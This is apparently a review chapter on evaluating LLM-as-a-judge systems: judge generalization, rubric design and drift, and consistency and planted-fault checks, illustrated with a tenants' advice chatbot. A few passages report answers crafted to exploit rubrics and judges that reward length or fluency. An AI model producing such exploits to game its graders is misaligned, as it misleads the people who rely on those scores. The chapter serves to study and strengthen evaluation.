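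On ToxicChat, a set of chatbot conversations labelled for toxicity, JudgeLM-33B was only slightly more accurate than a judge that never flagged anything would have been. JudgeLM-33B was 89.7% accurate and GPT-4 was 88.1% accurate. The precision and recall in the paper imply that only about one conversation in eight was toxic, so a judge that flagged nothing would have scored about 87%.

The two papers mostly agree where they overlap. On PandaLM's test set, Zhu and colleagues measured JudgeLM-7B at 65.1% and Huang and colleagues measured it at 68.2%. They differ mainly on GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues took their GPT-4 figure from the PandaLM paper, while Huang and colleagues tested a later version and got 75.8%. Compared with that later version, JudgeLM-33B is level and JudgeLM-7B is well behind.

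Otherwise, the papers disagree because they tested JudgeLM on different kinds of unseen data. Zhu and colleagues changed the questions and the source of the labels, but in most of their tests JudgeLM still rated answers for general quality or against a reference, as it had in training. Huang and colleagues changed the format and the criterion, and used answers designed to mislead. They also tested only the smallest JudgeLM model, while most of Zhu and colleagues' best results came from the largest.

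The JudgeLM paper contains evidence that a change of input format can make a judge less accurate. A version trained without reference answers agreed with the labels on 75.9% of pairs, but agreement fell to 73.1% when it was given reference answers, which ought to help. A version trained with references reached about 80%, as did one trained on a mixture of both formats. Developers can therefore train a judge to handle a change of format, but only if they know about the change in advance.

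### How long a trained judge lasts

Even if a user keeps the same format and criterion, the models being graded and the questions will change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask whether a judge trained on older models' answers can grade newer models, whether a judge trained on newer models' answers can grade older ones, and whether it matters if the judge saw the question in training.

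The researchers used two datasets with known answers: DeepScaleR, which has 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. They split the models that generated answers into a weak, mostly older group and a strong, mostly newer one. On DeepScaleR, the weak models solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the strong ones 42% to 50%. Each test pair had a right and a wrong answer from the same model. A judge scored a point only if it picked the right answer in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

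The base models were Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, though the paper gives MMLU-Pro results only for the last two. The researchers trained each model in three ways, using GPT-4o's judgments. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates correct judgments. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to favour a correct judgment over an incorrect one. The third method combines SFT and DPO. The table gives the range of results across base models and methods, in percentage points, calculated from the paper's accuracies.

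| Comparison | DeepScaleR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge trained on weak models: accuracy on strong models' answers minus accuracy on weak models' | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Strong models' answers: gain from training on strong models instead of weak | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| Weak models' answers: change from training on strong models instead of weak | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
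| Unseen questions minus questions seen in training | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.1 |

Every judge trained on weak models did worse on strong models' answers, and Singh and colleagues conclude that such judges are not future-proof. But the base models had the same problem before any training. On DeepScaleR, their accuracy was 3.5 points lower on strong models' answers, on average, and the trained judges' was 3.6 points lower. So the strong models' answers seem to be harder to judge for everyone. The gain from retraining is better evidence that judges go out of date. It was positive in every case, but small with SFT alone. (The text credits the largest gain, 7.6 points, to Mistral-24B with DPO, but the table of accuracies gives that judge 4.4 points and Ministral-8B with the combined method 7.6.)

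Judges lost little performance when evaluating answers from older generators, and some judges trained on strong models' answers evaluated weak models' answers better than judges trained on the weak models' answers. A user who retrains a judge for a new chatbot can probably keep using it for the old one.

Singh and colleagues also gave an old judge extra training on strong models' answers. With DPO on DeepScaleR, this raised accuracy on such answers by 3.3 points for Llama, 0.7 for Mistral-24B and 0 for Ministral, while training a judge on them from scratch raised it by 7.0, 4.4 and 4.3. These accuracies don't support the paper's claim that the extra training nearly closes the gap with a judge trained from scratch.

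The trained judges' accuracy dropped most on unseen questions, and in this case the training does seem to be responsible, because the untrained models' accuracy differed by less than two points between seen and unseen questions. The trained judges may have partly memorised the answers to their training questions. Even so, training helped a lot on unseen questions. The best judge, Mistral-24B with the combined method, scored 81.3% on seen questions and 71.1% on unseen ones, up from about 38% on both before training.

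The unseen questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, and the criterion was always correctness. A change of subject or criterion would probably reduce performance more.

### Judges that take the criterion as an input

Developers can also train a judge to apply whatever criterion the user writes. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *RewardAnything* with a reward model based on Qwen3-8B. The model receives a written principle, a prompt and a list of answers, and scores and ranks the answers by how well they follow the principle. The researchers put together 200 principles on content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 for training and 50 for testing. Four large models provided the reference rankings, and two people checked each ranking in the test set.

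RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B without the training and 82.5% for GPT-4.1, one of the four models that had provided the rankings. Yu and colleagues trained RewardAnything with reinforcement learning, rewarding rankings close to the reference. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data instead lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 62.3%.

This is good evidence that a small judge can handle new principles of a familiar kind. But all 50 test principles came from the same collection as the training principles, and most concern general qualities of writing, such as an encouraging tone or a clear structure. A principle such as "Names the next step and its deadline" is more specific. A judge can also get many pairs right without the principle, since accuracy was still 67.4% when Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing.

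The same problem is more serious in PrincipleBench, a human-labelled test from *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). *RLBFF* trained a reward model to answer yes or no to whether a response satisfies a principle, using 1,414 distinct principles extracted from people's written feedback. The model scored 91.6% on PrincipleBench, but a similar model given no principle scored 89.5%, a difference of about ten of the 487 pairs. RewardAnything scored 73.5%, partly because it had to choose correctly with the answers in both orders, while the other two models scored each answer separately. PrincipleBench covers seven qualities, including clarity, accuracy and relevance, which are also the most common themes in the *RLBFF* model's training data, so a high score is weak evidence of how well the model would apply an unfamiliar principle.

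A more direct test reverses the criterion and checks whether the verdict changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), unrelated to Zheng and colleagues' similarly named paper, applies this test to 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The verdict flipped as it should in only 16.8% of cases with answers from Gemma and 32.2% with answers from Llama. Mistral-7B, a fairly weak model, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain so many failures. The test would work on any judge that accepts a written criterion.

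*AdaPRA* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Its judge takes rubrics as input and grades long data-science runs, including the files they produce. The judge can also revise the rubrics, so users would need to check that the revised versions still describe what they want to measure.

### How to read a claim that a judge generalizes

How much any such claim shows depends on what the developers kept out of training. The table lists this for five of the tests above.

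| Test | Inputs | Generator | Criterion | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM on PandaLM's test set | New, half in new categories | Some overlap | Same | Same |
| Prometheus on JudgeLM's test set | New | New | New | New |
| Singh and colleagues, newer generators | New, from same dataset | New | Same | Same |
| Singh and colleagues, unseen questions | New, from same dataset | Same | Same | Same |
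| RewardAnything on its 50 test principles | New | Similar | New, from same collection | Same |

*EvoLM* (2026) reports that its trained rubrics generalize because they also help when the judge is a different model from the one used in training. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the rubrics raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 39.7% to 62.4%. This result is useful to someone who wants to change judge models, but it doesn't show whether the method works for a new criterion.

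For the tenants' service, the inputs, the generator and the criterion would all be new. If the service wants a local judge for privacy, it should look for one whose developers tested it on unseen criteria, in the format the service plans to use. It could add that judge to its shortlist and run it on the caseworkers' 200 answers, once with the criterion in the prompt and once without. If the verdicts hardly change, the judge is probably grading general quality, and may well pass a kind and fluent answer that gives no deadline.

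## Writing a criterion that can be tested

The test on the caseworkers' 200 answers assumes that the caseworkers have settled what they are grading. Often they haven't, because they wrote the criterion before seeing the difficult cases. For example, "Names the next step and its deadline" doesn't specify how to grade an answer in which the chatbot correctly tells a tenant to report a broken boiler to the landlord, a step that may have no deadline. Unless the caseworkers decide whether that answer passes, its grade will depend on how the judge interprets the criterion.

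Longer rubrics have the same problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a detailed rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. The rubric relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification", which people from different political traditions interpret differently, so the judge has to pick one interpretation before scoring.

### How grading changes the criterion

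*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks, and reports that people discovered their criteria while using it. The user starts with a prompt and a set of outputs. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks, either as short Python programs or as prompts for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen keeps the candidate for each criterion that best matches those grades. Its final report card gives the share of bad outputs that the checks catch and the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail.

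Nine practitioners who had built LLM products each used the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had picked out and described up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, with instructions not to extract hashtags. Six participants started by asking for suggested criteria, one by writing a criterion, and two by grading some outputs.

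Grading changed what the participants wanted to check, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades.

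Participants interpreted the rule about hashtags in two ways. One didn't want "Nike" in the output at all if it came from "#Nike", while another accepted "Nike" without the hash sign. EvalGen gave them both the same program, which looked for a hash sign, so it matched only the second person's grades. Participants' ratings of whether the finished checks agreed with their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. Shankar and colleagues attributed the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria.

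The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also had to grade some outputs to work out their criteria. Someone who fixes the criteria before reading any outputs may therefore choose the wrong ones. Both participants who graded first found it useful, and one who did not grade first thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples before starting.

This was a small study, and most participants were grading a task someone else had set. Caseworkers who have given housing advice for years probably have more settled views, but experts' judgments also vary. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. The average rose by only 0.44 points on a ten-point scale,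 which could be chance, so much of the variation looks like individual inconsistency rather than a general change of standards.

Some drift also makes a criterion worse. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule were fitting their standard to what the model produced. After reading 50 answers that give no deadline, a caseworker might start to accept "soon" in the same way. A change to the criterion should come from a better understanding of what tenants need, not from the chatbot's failure rate.

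### Revise, freeze, then test on fresh outputs

The practical answer is to let the criterion change for a while and then stop. The tenants' service could do it like this:

1. Two or more caseworkers grade a first batch of, say, 60 answers, and write down their reason for every fail and every doubtful case.
2. They discuss the doubtful cases, reword the criterion and regrade the batch. They also run the judge on it and adjust the judge's prompt.
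3. They freeze the criterion, the prompt, the model and its settings.
4. They label a fresh set of answers using the frozen wording, and only then run the judge on that set.

The 200 labelled answers should be this fresh set. If the caseworkers had used them to revise the criterion, the judge's agreement on them would be too high, for two reasons.

When a criterion is revised to settle disagreements, the new wording is fitted to the answers that caused them. Suppose the judge agrees with the caseworkers on 48 of the first 60 answers, or 80%. After looking at the 12 disagreements, the caseworkers add clauses that resolve nine of them, and agreement rises to 57 out of 60, or 95%. A new batch will contain some of the same problems and some that nobody has thought of, so agreement will probably be lower than 95%.

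The other reason is luck. Imagine ten wordings that would all give 80% agreement in the long run. On a batch of 60, chance alone makes their scores vary, with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 60) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning wording would score about 88% without being any better than the rest. (Real wordings lead to many of the same errors, which makes the effect smaller.)

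*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports a drop of this kind. The researchers labelled 540 outputs for faithfulness to the input and repeatedly adjusted a judge prompt to bring a DeepSeek model's judgments closer to their labels. On 108 fresh outputs, DeepSeek's weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, fell from 0.555 to 0.350. Kimi, which was not used in the tuning, went from 0.712 to 0.711. Some of DeepSeek's drop may be chance because the fresh sample was small, but the researchers would not have seen the drop without it. They chose Kimi as their main judge.

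The same caution applies to agreement between people. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends that experts with a kappa below 0.61 review the samples they disagreed on, update the rubric to cover them, and repeat until they reach 0.61. This is a sensible way to revise a rubric, but if the experts keep rating the same samples, a high final kappa may show only that they now agree on those samples.

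A model can do some of the rewording if it has trusted labels to check the results against. In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite the prompts of judges that review code changes at Meta. They revised each prompt on one set of changes, chose the best version on another, and tested it on a third. On 85 test tasks, one judge's chance-corrected agreement with the results of running the code rose from 0.36 to 0.60.

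Without human labels, rewording seems to help much less. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges apply existing rubrics, then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. On the news summaries in SummEval, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 from 0.577 (on a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa). Rewriting randomly chosen clauses produced almost none of this gain. But the judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change, and on two other datasets neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Disagreement among judges can help find vague wording, but somebody still has to decide what the wording should mean.

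Even frozen wording may need revising when the system being judged changes. When the coding agent at Meta changed, Shahidi and colleagues revised its judge again. The new version scored 0.51 to the old one's 0.16 on 17 fresh code changes from the current workflow, but −0.02 to the old one's 0.50 on 16 from earlier workflows. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the tenants' service should repeat the procedure when it replaces its chatbot. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that rubric edits that preserve a judge's agreement with a benchmark can still change its preferences on unseen domains, so rechecking a familiar benchmark wouldn't be enough.

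### Rubrics that leave the verdict open

Even if every criterion in a rubric is clear, the rubric may not determine which of two answers is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to someone asking how to get to campus. Reply A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Reply B recommends one way and uses at most 12 words. The rubric has one criterion for each of these four qualities but assigns them no weights. If A's two qualities are weighted 0.35 each and B's 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin.

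More generally, let xₖ be +1 if A is better on criterion k, −1 if B is better, and 0 if they are equal, and let wₖ be the weight of that criterion. A wins if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d > 0

and B wins if the sum is negative. The rubric supports a winner only if the sum has the same sign for every set of weights that the user would accept. If any positive weights are acceptable, one answer must be better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

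Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to see what judges do when this condition fails. They generated answers to simple tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units, that met or missed five yes-or-no criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and use of a required word. This gave 4,200 pairs of answers from 700 tasks. In 2,566 pairs, one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In 289, the answers were equal, and in the remaining 1,345, each answer was better on at least one criterion. In the prompt, they instructed the judge to call these conflicts "underdetermined" and not to use weights or majority votes.

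In the simplest version, the prompt listed which answer had won each criterion, so the judges didn't have to read the answers. Six open models, running without step-by-step reasoning, handled every non-conflicting pair correctly but picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicting pairs, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels A and B. In 577 cases a model chose the same answer both times, and every time that answer had won more criteria, which matches the majority rule that the prompt had banned.

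Reasoning almost eliminated these errors. With it switched on, three models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments on similar lists. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the user has left out. GPT-6.1-sol read the full answers for 200 conflicts, in both orders. When the prompt included the rule, it never picked a winner. When the prompt left trade-offs unspecified, it picked one in 176 of 400 trials (44%), and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. (The output format changed along with the instructions, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.)

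A judge can be right to pick a winner that the rubric doesn't support. If one answer is correct and the other is merely short, nearly every user would want the correct one. But the judge may also apply a rule the user would reject, and the user couldn't tell from the scores. For example, if the judge picked the answer that won on the most criteria, good format and concision would outweigh correctness.

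Pan and colleagues recommend either declaring the trade-off or letting the judge decline to choose. The declaration doesn't need exact weights. They used HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. Choosing an answer only when it was worse on none of the criteria settled 78.0% of the comparisons, and contradicted the person's overall choice in 0.9% of those where the person had picked a winner. Declaring only that each weight lay between 0.2 and 0.4 settled another 2.5% of the comparisons, but less reliably, with contradictions in 3.9% of them.

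Even with an explicit rule for combining criteria, a judge may score the individual criteria differently from people. GPT-6.1-sol was given the rule, but on 23 real pairs that four raters agreed were conflicts, it still picked a winner in 16 of 45 usable trials because its scores on individual criteria differed from the raters'. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* used reversed rubrics to show that judges can ignore even a clear criterion, so users have to test for that separately.

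### Criteria missing from the rubric

The judge can't apply a requirement that nobody has written down, and asking a model to write the rubric only partly solves this. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write criteria for four datasets. The models usually produced five to eight per dataset, most of which matched something in the human rubric. That shows the suggestions were sensible, but such a short list can still leave out something important.

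In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) measured what such rubrics leave out in legal and financial due diligence, where reviewers check documents before a merger, acquisition or large contract. GPT-5.6-sol read each task's documents and proposed criteria in five ways, such as going through the contracts one provision at a time or following one company across several documents. On four test tasks, the researchers compared its proposals with rubrics of 58 to 73 criteria written by senior practitioners.

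The model produced 336 to 478 candidates per task, which together covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria on average. Few people would want to grade with 400 criteria, so the researchers had an automatic method rank them. The top 60 covered only 34.9%. When the researchers instead used the expert rubric to choose 60, these covered the full 87.6%. Most of the requirements missing from the short rubric were therefore among the candidates, but the automatic method ranked them too low to be included.

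The ranking method caused part of the gap. It scored each candidate by its similarity to its five nearest neighbours, which favours requirements the model has expressed in many ways over ones it has mentioned once. A better method might close much of the gap, though two attempts to have an LLM prune the list worsened the overall match with the expert rubric. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only four test tasks and the same model judged which criteria matched.

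Shankar and colleagues also found that it helps to have people choose the criteria. They compared EvalGen with SPADE, an automatic system that chooses its own criteria, on descriptions of Amazon products. EvalGen's four checks, based on criteria people chose, caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both systems wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls, both caught a third of the bad outputs, but EvalGen needed three checks and SPADE five. The tenants' service could likewise ask a model for a long list of criteria and have caseworkers choose from it, looking especially for those that cover rare but serious errors.

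### The rubric as a measurement specification

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric as the specification of a measurement, because the same model with a new rubric is a new judge. If the rubric requires only that answers be "helpful, factual, and clear", a judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises customers 60 days to return a product when the shop allows 30. A more specific rubric might prevent this error, even with the same model.

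They propose five checks on the design of each criterion. The table applies them to the tenants' service.

| Check | Problem with the draft criterion | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Does it measure one thing? | It combines a step, a deadline and a ban on invented rights | Ask three separate questions |
| Are its conditions consistent? | It demands a deadline even when none exists | Require one only where it applies |
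| Can the judge check it from what it sees? | The judge may not know the relevant housing law | Supply a reference sheet |
| Are pass and fail concrete? | "Within 14 days" has no starting point | Require a date, or a period and its start |
| Is it clear when it applies? | Some tenants only want a term explained | Exclude questions that call for no action |

The check on whether the judge can see the evidence it needs is easy to overlook, because a failure there looks like a problem with the wording. Shahidi and colleagues had two teams of engineers review 36 faulty code changes without seeing the tests that had exposed the faults. One team failed to mark 33 of the changes as incorrect, and the other failed to mark 32. Rewording the judge's prompt would not supply evidence that people couldn't find either. Similarly, caseworkers may recognise a made-up legal right from memory, but the judge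 needs the law in its prompt.

Roy and colleagues also measure how well judges agree when they use a rubric, how well the rubric predicts human preferences, and how easily a bad answer can exploit it. They audited rubrics from six methods, and none was best on every measure. Rubrics from one method, Inverse CAI, produced the second-highest agreement among judges but also the highest rate of successful exploits, 52%. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that a rubric is hard to exploit.

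Small edits, such as capping the score, stating what not to reward, or specifying when a criterion applies, can close some loopholes. Such edits cut the exploit rate for PReMISE's own rubrics from 46.4% to 36.0% and barely changed agreement among judges. These rates are approximate because LLMs wrote, judged and verified the exploits, and people who checked exploits the verifier had flagged confirmed only about 73% of them. PReMISE is also meant for general preferences, not strict requirements like the tenants' deadline. The service would benefit more from the design checks and the edits than from the preference scores.

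### An answer with the right step and no deadline

Under the draft criterion, an answer that names the right step but gives no deadline fails. That is the right verdict for an eviction notice, because a tenant who does the right thing too late may lose the chance to respond. It is the wrong verdict for the broken boiler if no deadline applies. And if the tenant hasn't given the date on a notice, the chatbot can't work out the final day, but it can explain how to count it. After grading their first batch, the caseworkers might replace the draft with three questions:

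1. Does the answer name the correct next step?
2. If that step has a deadline, does the answer give the correct date, or the correct number of days and the event from which they run?
3. Does the reference sheet support every legal right that the answer mentions?

An answer passes only if it gets a yes on all three questions. Question 2 counts as a yes when there is no deadline. "Reply to the court" therefore fails if a deadline applies, and "report the boiler to your landlord" can pass. Caseworkers may still find that some answers deserve more than one label, and the later comparison between the judge and people has to allow for this.

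Comparing two chatbots also requires a rule for when both answers fail the criterion. For example, one answer might name the right step without its deadline, while the other gives a correct deadline for the wrong step. The service could call that a tie, or it could prefer the answer with the right step, because a tenant can look up a missing deadline but may never learn that the step was wrong. Either rule would work, provided the caseworkers write it into the criterion before they label the 200 answers.

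## Checks that need no human labels

Labelling the 200 answers will take a lot of caseworkers' time, so the tenants' service should check the judge for obvious faults first. It can do this without knowing which verdicts are right, as long as it knows how two verdicts should relate. For example, the judge should give the same verdict when it sees the same answer twice, and it should fail an answer it previously passed if someone changes the deadline to a wrong one. The service should run these checks on answers outside the 200 while it is still revising the judge's prompt, because a failed check will often lead to a new prompt.

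### Repeating, swapping and rewording

The simplest check is to send the judge the same request twice. If the judge compares pairs, the service should also swap the order of the two answers. In Norman and colleagues' tests, this swap changed Llama 3.3 70B's verdict on a quarter of JudgeBench pairs. The service should then reword the instructions without changing what they ask. The verdict should stay the same in each case.

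Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items from four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, picking the more relevant of two passages, and picking the better of two chatbot answers. Each judge saw each item under two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and saw each wording twice. The repeats matter because a judge that gives varying verdicts on identical requests will also seem sensitive to wording. The researchers therefore calculated:

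cost of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats

On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points on coherence, 5.7 on true or false statements, 4.5 on chatbot answers and 3.4 on passages. Models from the same company tend to resemble each other, and after the researchers allowed for this, only the first two drops were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest effect they considered important. Much of the extra drop on coherence came from the five-point scale. When the researchers converted the ratings to "high" (4 or 5) and "low", the drop on coherence shrank to 7.4 points. This is a good reason for the tenants' service to ask yes-or-no questions.

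A noisy judge can look less sensitive to wording than it is. Let pₖ be the probability that the judge returns verdict k under one wording, and qₖ the probability under the other. Two runs with different wordings agree with probability Σpₖqₖ, and two runs with the same wording agree with probability ½(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²), averaged over the two wordings. The expected difference is:

Σpₖqₖ − ½(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²) = −½Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²

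If a judge always passes an answer under one wording and always fails it under the other, the difference is −1. If it passes the answer 70% of the time under one wording and 30% under the other, the difference is only −½(0.4² + 0.4²) = −0.16. Because inconsistency shrinks the difference in this way, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret the result when a judge agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of repeats.

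This happened when Claude Haiku 4.5 ran in an agent program that sent it items in batches of 50. Its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, even though the judge had become less stable. A service should therefore test its judge in the software that will run it.

The study included no OpenAI models, and nobody independently confirmed that the two wordings in each pair call for the same judgment. An earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, had two faults that are easy to repeat. The correct answer always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. One rewording also reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no".

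### Reliability statistics from educational testing

Researchers can also analyse rewordings with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate students' abilities and the properties of exam questions from the same set of answers. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) treat versions of the judge's prompt as the exam questions and the graded outputs as the students. They made three variants of each prompt, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Their model gives the probability that output j gets a score of at least k under prompt version p:

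P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ)))

Here θⱼ is the output's quality as the judge measures it, αₚ is how sharply that prompt version separates better outputs from worse ones, and βₚₖ is the quality at which an output has a 50% chance of scoring k or more.

The fitted model gives two statistics. The first, C_V, measures how much the spread of quality among outputs with the same score changes from one prompt version to another, and should be below about 0.1. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, and should be above 0.7. None of the seven models met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met both on three of the four SummEval criteria, but its C_V on the fourth, coherence, was 0.29.

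More detailed instructions often made the scores steadier, but not always. When Choi and colleagues had judges rate how natural a dialogue sounded, adding detailed instructions and asking the judge to reason first cut GPT-4o's C_V from 0.28 to 0.01 but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 0.11 to 0.47.

C_V also can't detect a new wording that raises every score by one point, because the same outputs would still share a score. Such a shift could change the pass rate. For a pass-or-fail judge, counting changed verdicts is simpler and more informative.

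A judge that passes every answer would get a perfect score on all these checks, so the service also needs checks in which the verdict should change.

### Removing or changing the criterion

One way to test whether a judge uses the criterion is to remove it from the prompt. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave judges increasingly detailed instructions on eight datasets with human ratings. In the shortest prompt, they asked for a quality score from 1 to 5. In the next, they named a criterion, such as coherence, and in the longest, they defined the criterion and each score.

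They compared these with a score that involves no instructions about quality. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of n words or word pieces, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | the task and the earlier words))

A predictable text has low perplexity. The table gives average correlations with human ratings.

| Model | Perplexity only | General quality | Criterion named | Full rubric |
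|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Not tested | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion helped GPT-4 Turbo a little, and defining it added almost nothing. Mistral's perplexity predicted human ratings better than any score Mistral gave. Averaged across models, perplexity also predicted them better than the full rubric on SummEval's news summaries (0.408 against 0.376), but it did much worse on step-by-step reasoning (0.159 against 0.392), where a fluent answer can easily be wrong.

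These results may mean that the judges did not use the rubric, or that their training had already covered what people mean by "coherence". Their training did not cover the tenants' service's rule about deadlines, so the full wording ought to matter more there. The models are also old, and current ones probably follow rubrics better.

Murugadoss and colleagues needed human ratings to calculate their correlations, but a user can compare a judge's verdicts under different prompts without them. Besides running its judge with and without the criterion, the tenants' service could try an unrelated criterion such as "Is the tone friendly?" It should include answers that meet one criterion but not the other, such as a warm reply with no deadline and a curt one with the right deadline. The verdicts on these answers should change with the prompt.

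Reversing the criterion is a stricter version of the check. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tried this on HealthBench, and fewer than a third of verdicts flipped. A changed verdict shows only that the criterion had some effect, and the judge may still have misunderstood it.

If one prompt contains several questions, the service should also vary the questions around the one it is testing. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the verdict on a single rubric item can change when the other items in the prompt change, even though the response stays the same.

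### Planting a known fault

Another way to change the correct verdict is to damage a good answer. The damaged version needs no human label because its flaw is already known. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses simple programs that cut the last sentences, shuffle sentences, alter numbers, delete names or repeat sentences. Repetition makes an answer longer and worse, so a judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length.

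Language models can plant subtler faults, but their output needs checking. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test set in which a model's supposedly incorrect answers produced a false result. The standard robustness procedures missed the problem and made the false result look more convincing. When the researchers planted a similar problem in a set of mechanically edited answers, a simple comparison of the original and edited texts detected it every time.

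*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses models to write the edits and lets people review them. GPT-4o mini rewrote responses to break the rubric, to reverse the correct label, or to change only the wording, length or layout. Gemini 3 Pro then checked most of the edits. When the correct label was reversed, four judges gave the new correct verdict on an average of 50% of responses in FORTRESS, a benchmark about security and public safety, and 63% in HarmBench, which covers harmful content. They did better on records of AI agents at work. Of 16 records with added violations, three judges each caught 14 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. Most tests had only about ten items, so the differences between judges could be due to chance. Human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 agent records that the model had edited.

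Dev and colleagues' scoring makes some results hard to interpret. They count how often the judge's verdict matches the expected label, so a judge that misgrades an essay and every reformatted copy of it in the same way fails the formatting test, even though the formatting had no effect. On student essays, the judges matched the expected score for 37.5% of exact repeats and for 35% to 52.5% of reformatted copies, which is weak evidence that formatting caused the errors.

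A better method compares each edited answer with its own original. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) credits a judge only with the warnings that the fault itself causes:

effect of the fault = share of faulty versions flagged − share of clean versions flagged

A judge that flags everything scores 0. So does a judge whose input doesn't show the fault, for example when an AI agent makes a mistake at an intermediate step and the judge receives only the final answer, which the mistake didn't change.

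Judges also detect some kinds of fault better than others. *EngTrace* (2025) planted one fault in each of 120 correct engineering answers. Half were one-digit slips, and the other half misstated a rule or formula without changing any digits. Four judges recognised at most about a third of the misstated rules as errors. Chen and colleagues found that judges often noticed edits that made a scientific claim broader, but largely missed edits that made it more certain. The tenants' service should therefore test changes in certainty, such as replacing "you may be able to challenge the notice" with "you have a right to challenge the notice", as well as changes to numbers.

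### Damage in known steps

Instead of planting one fault, a tester can produce several versions of increasing severity and see whether the scores fall in the same order. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, had models rewrite reference texts at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase to severe invention. They used the results to rank older automatic measures such as BLEU and COMET, not LLM judges. A measure ranked highly if its scores followed the level of damage closely. The researchers then compared this ranking with one based on agreement with human ratings:

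meta-correlation = ρ(r_human, r_synthetic)

Here r_human lists each measure's correlation with human judgments, r_synthetic lists its correlation with the level of damage, and ρ is the rank correlation between the two lists.

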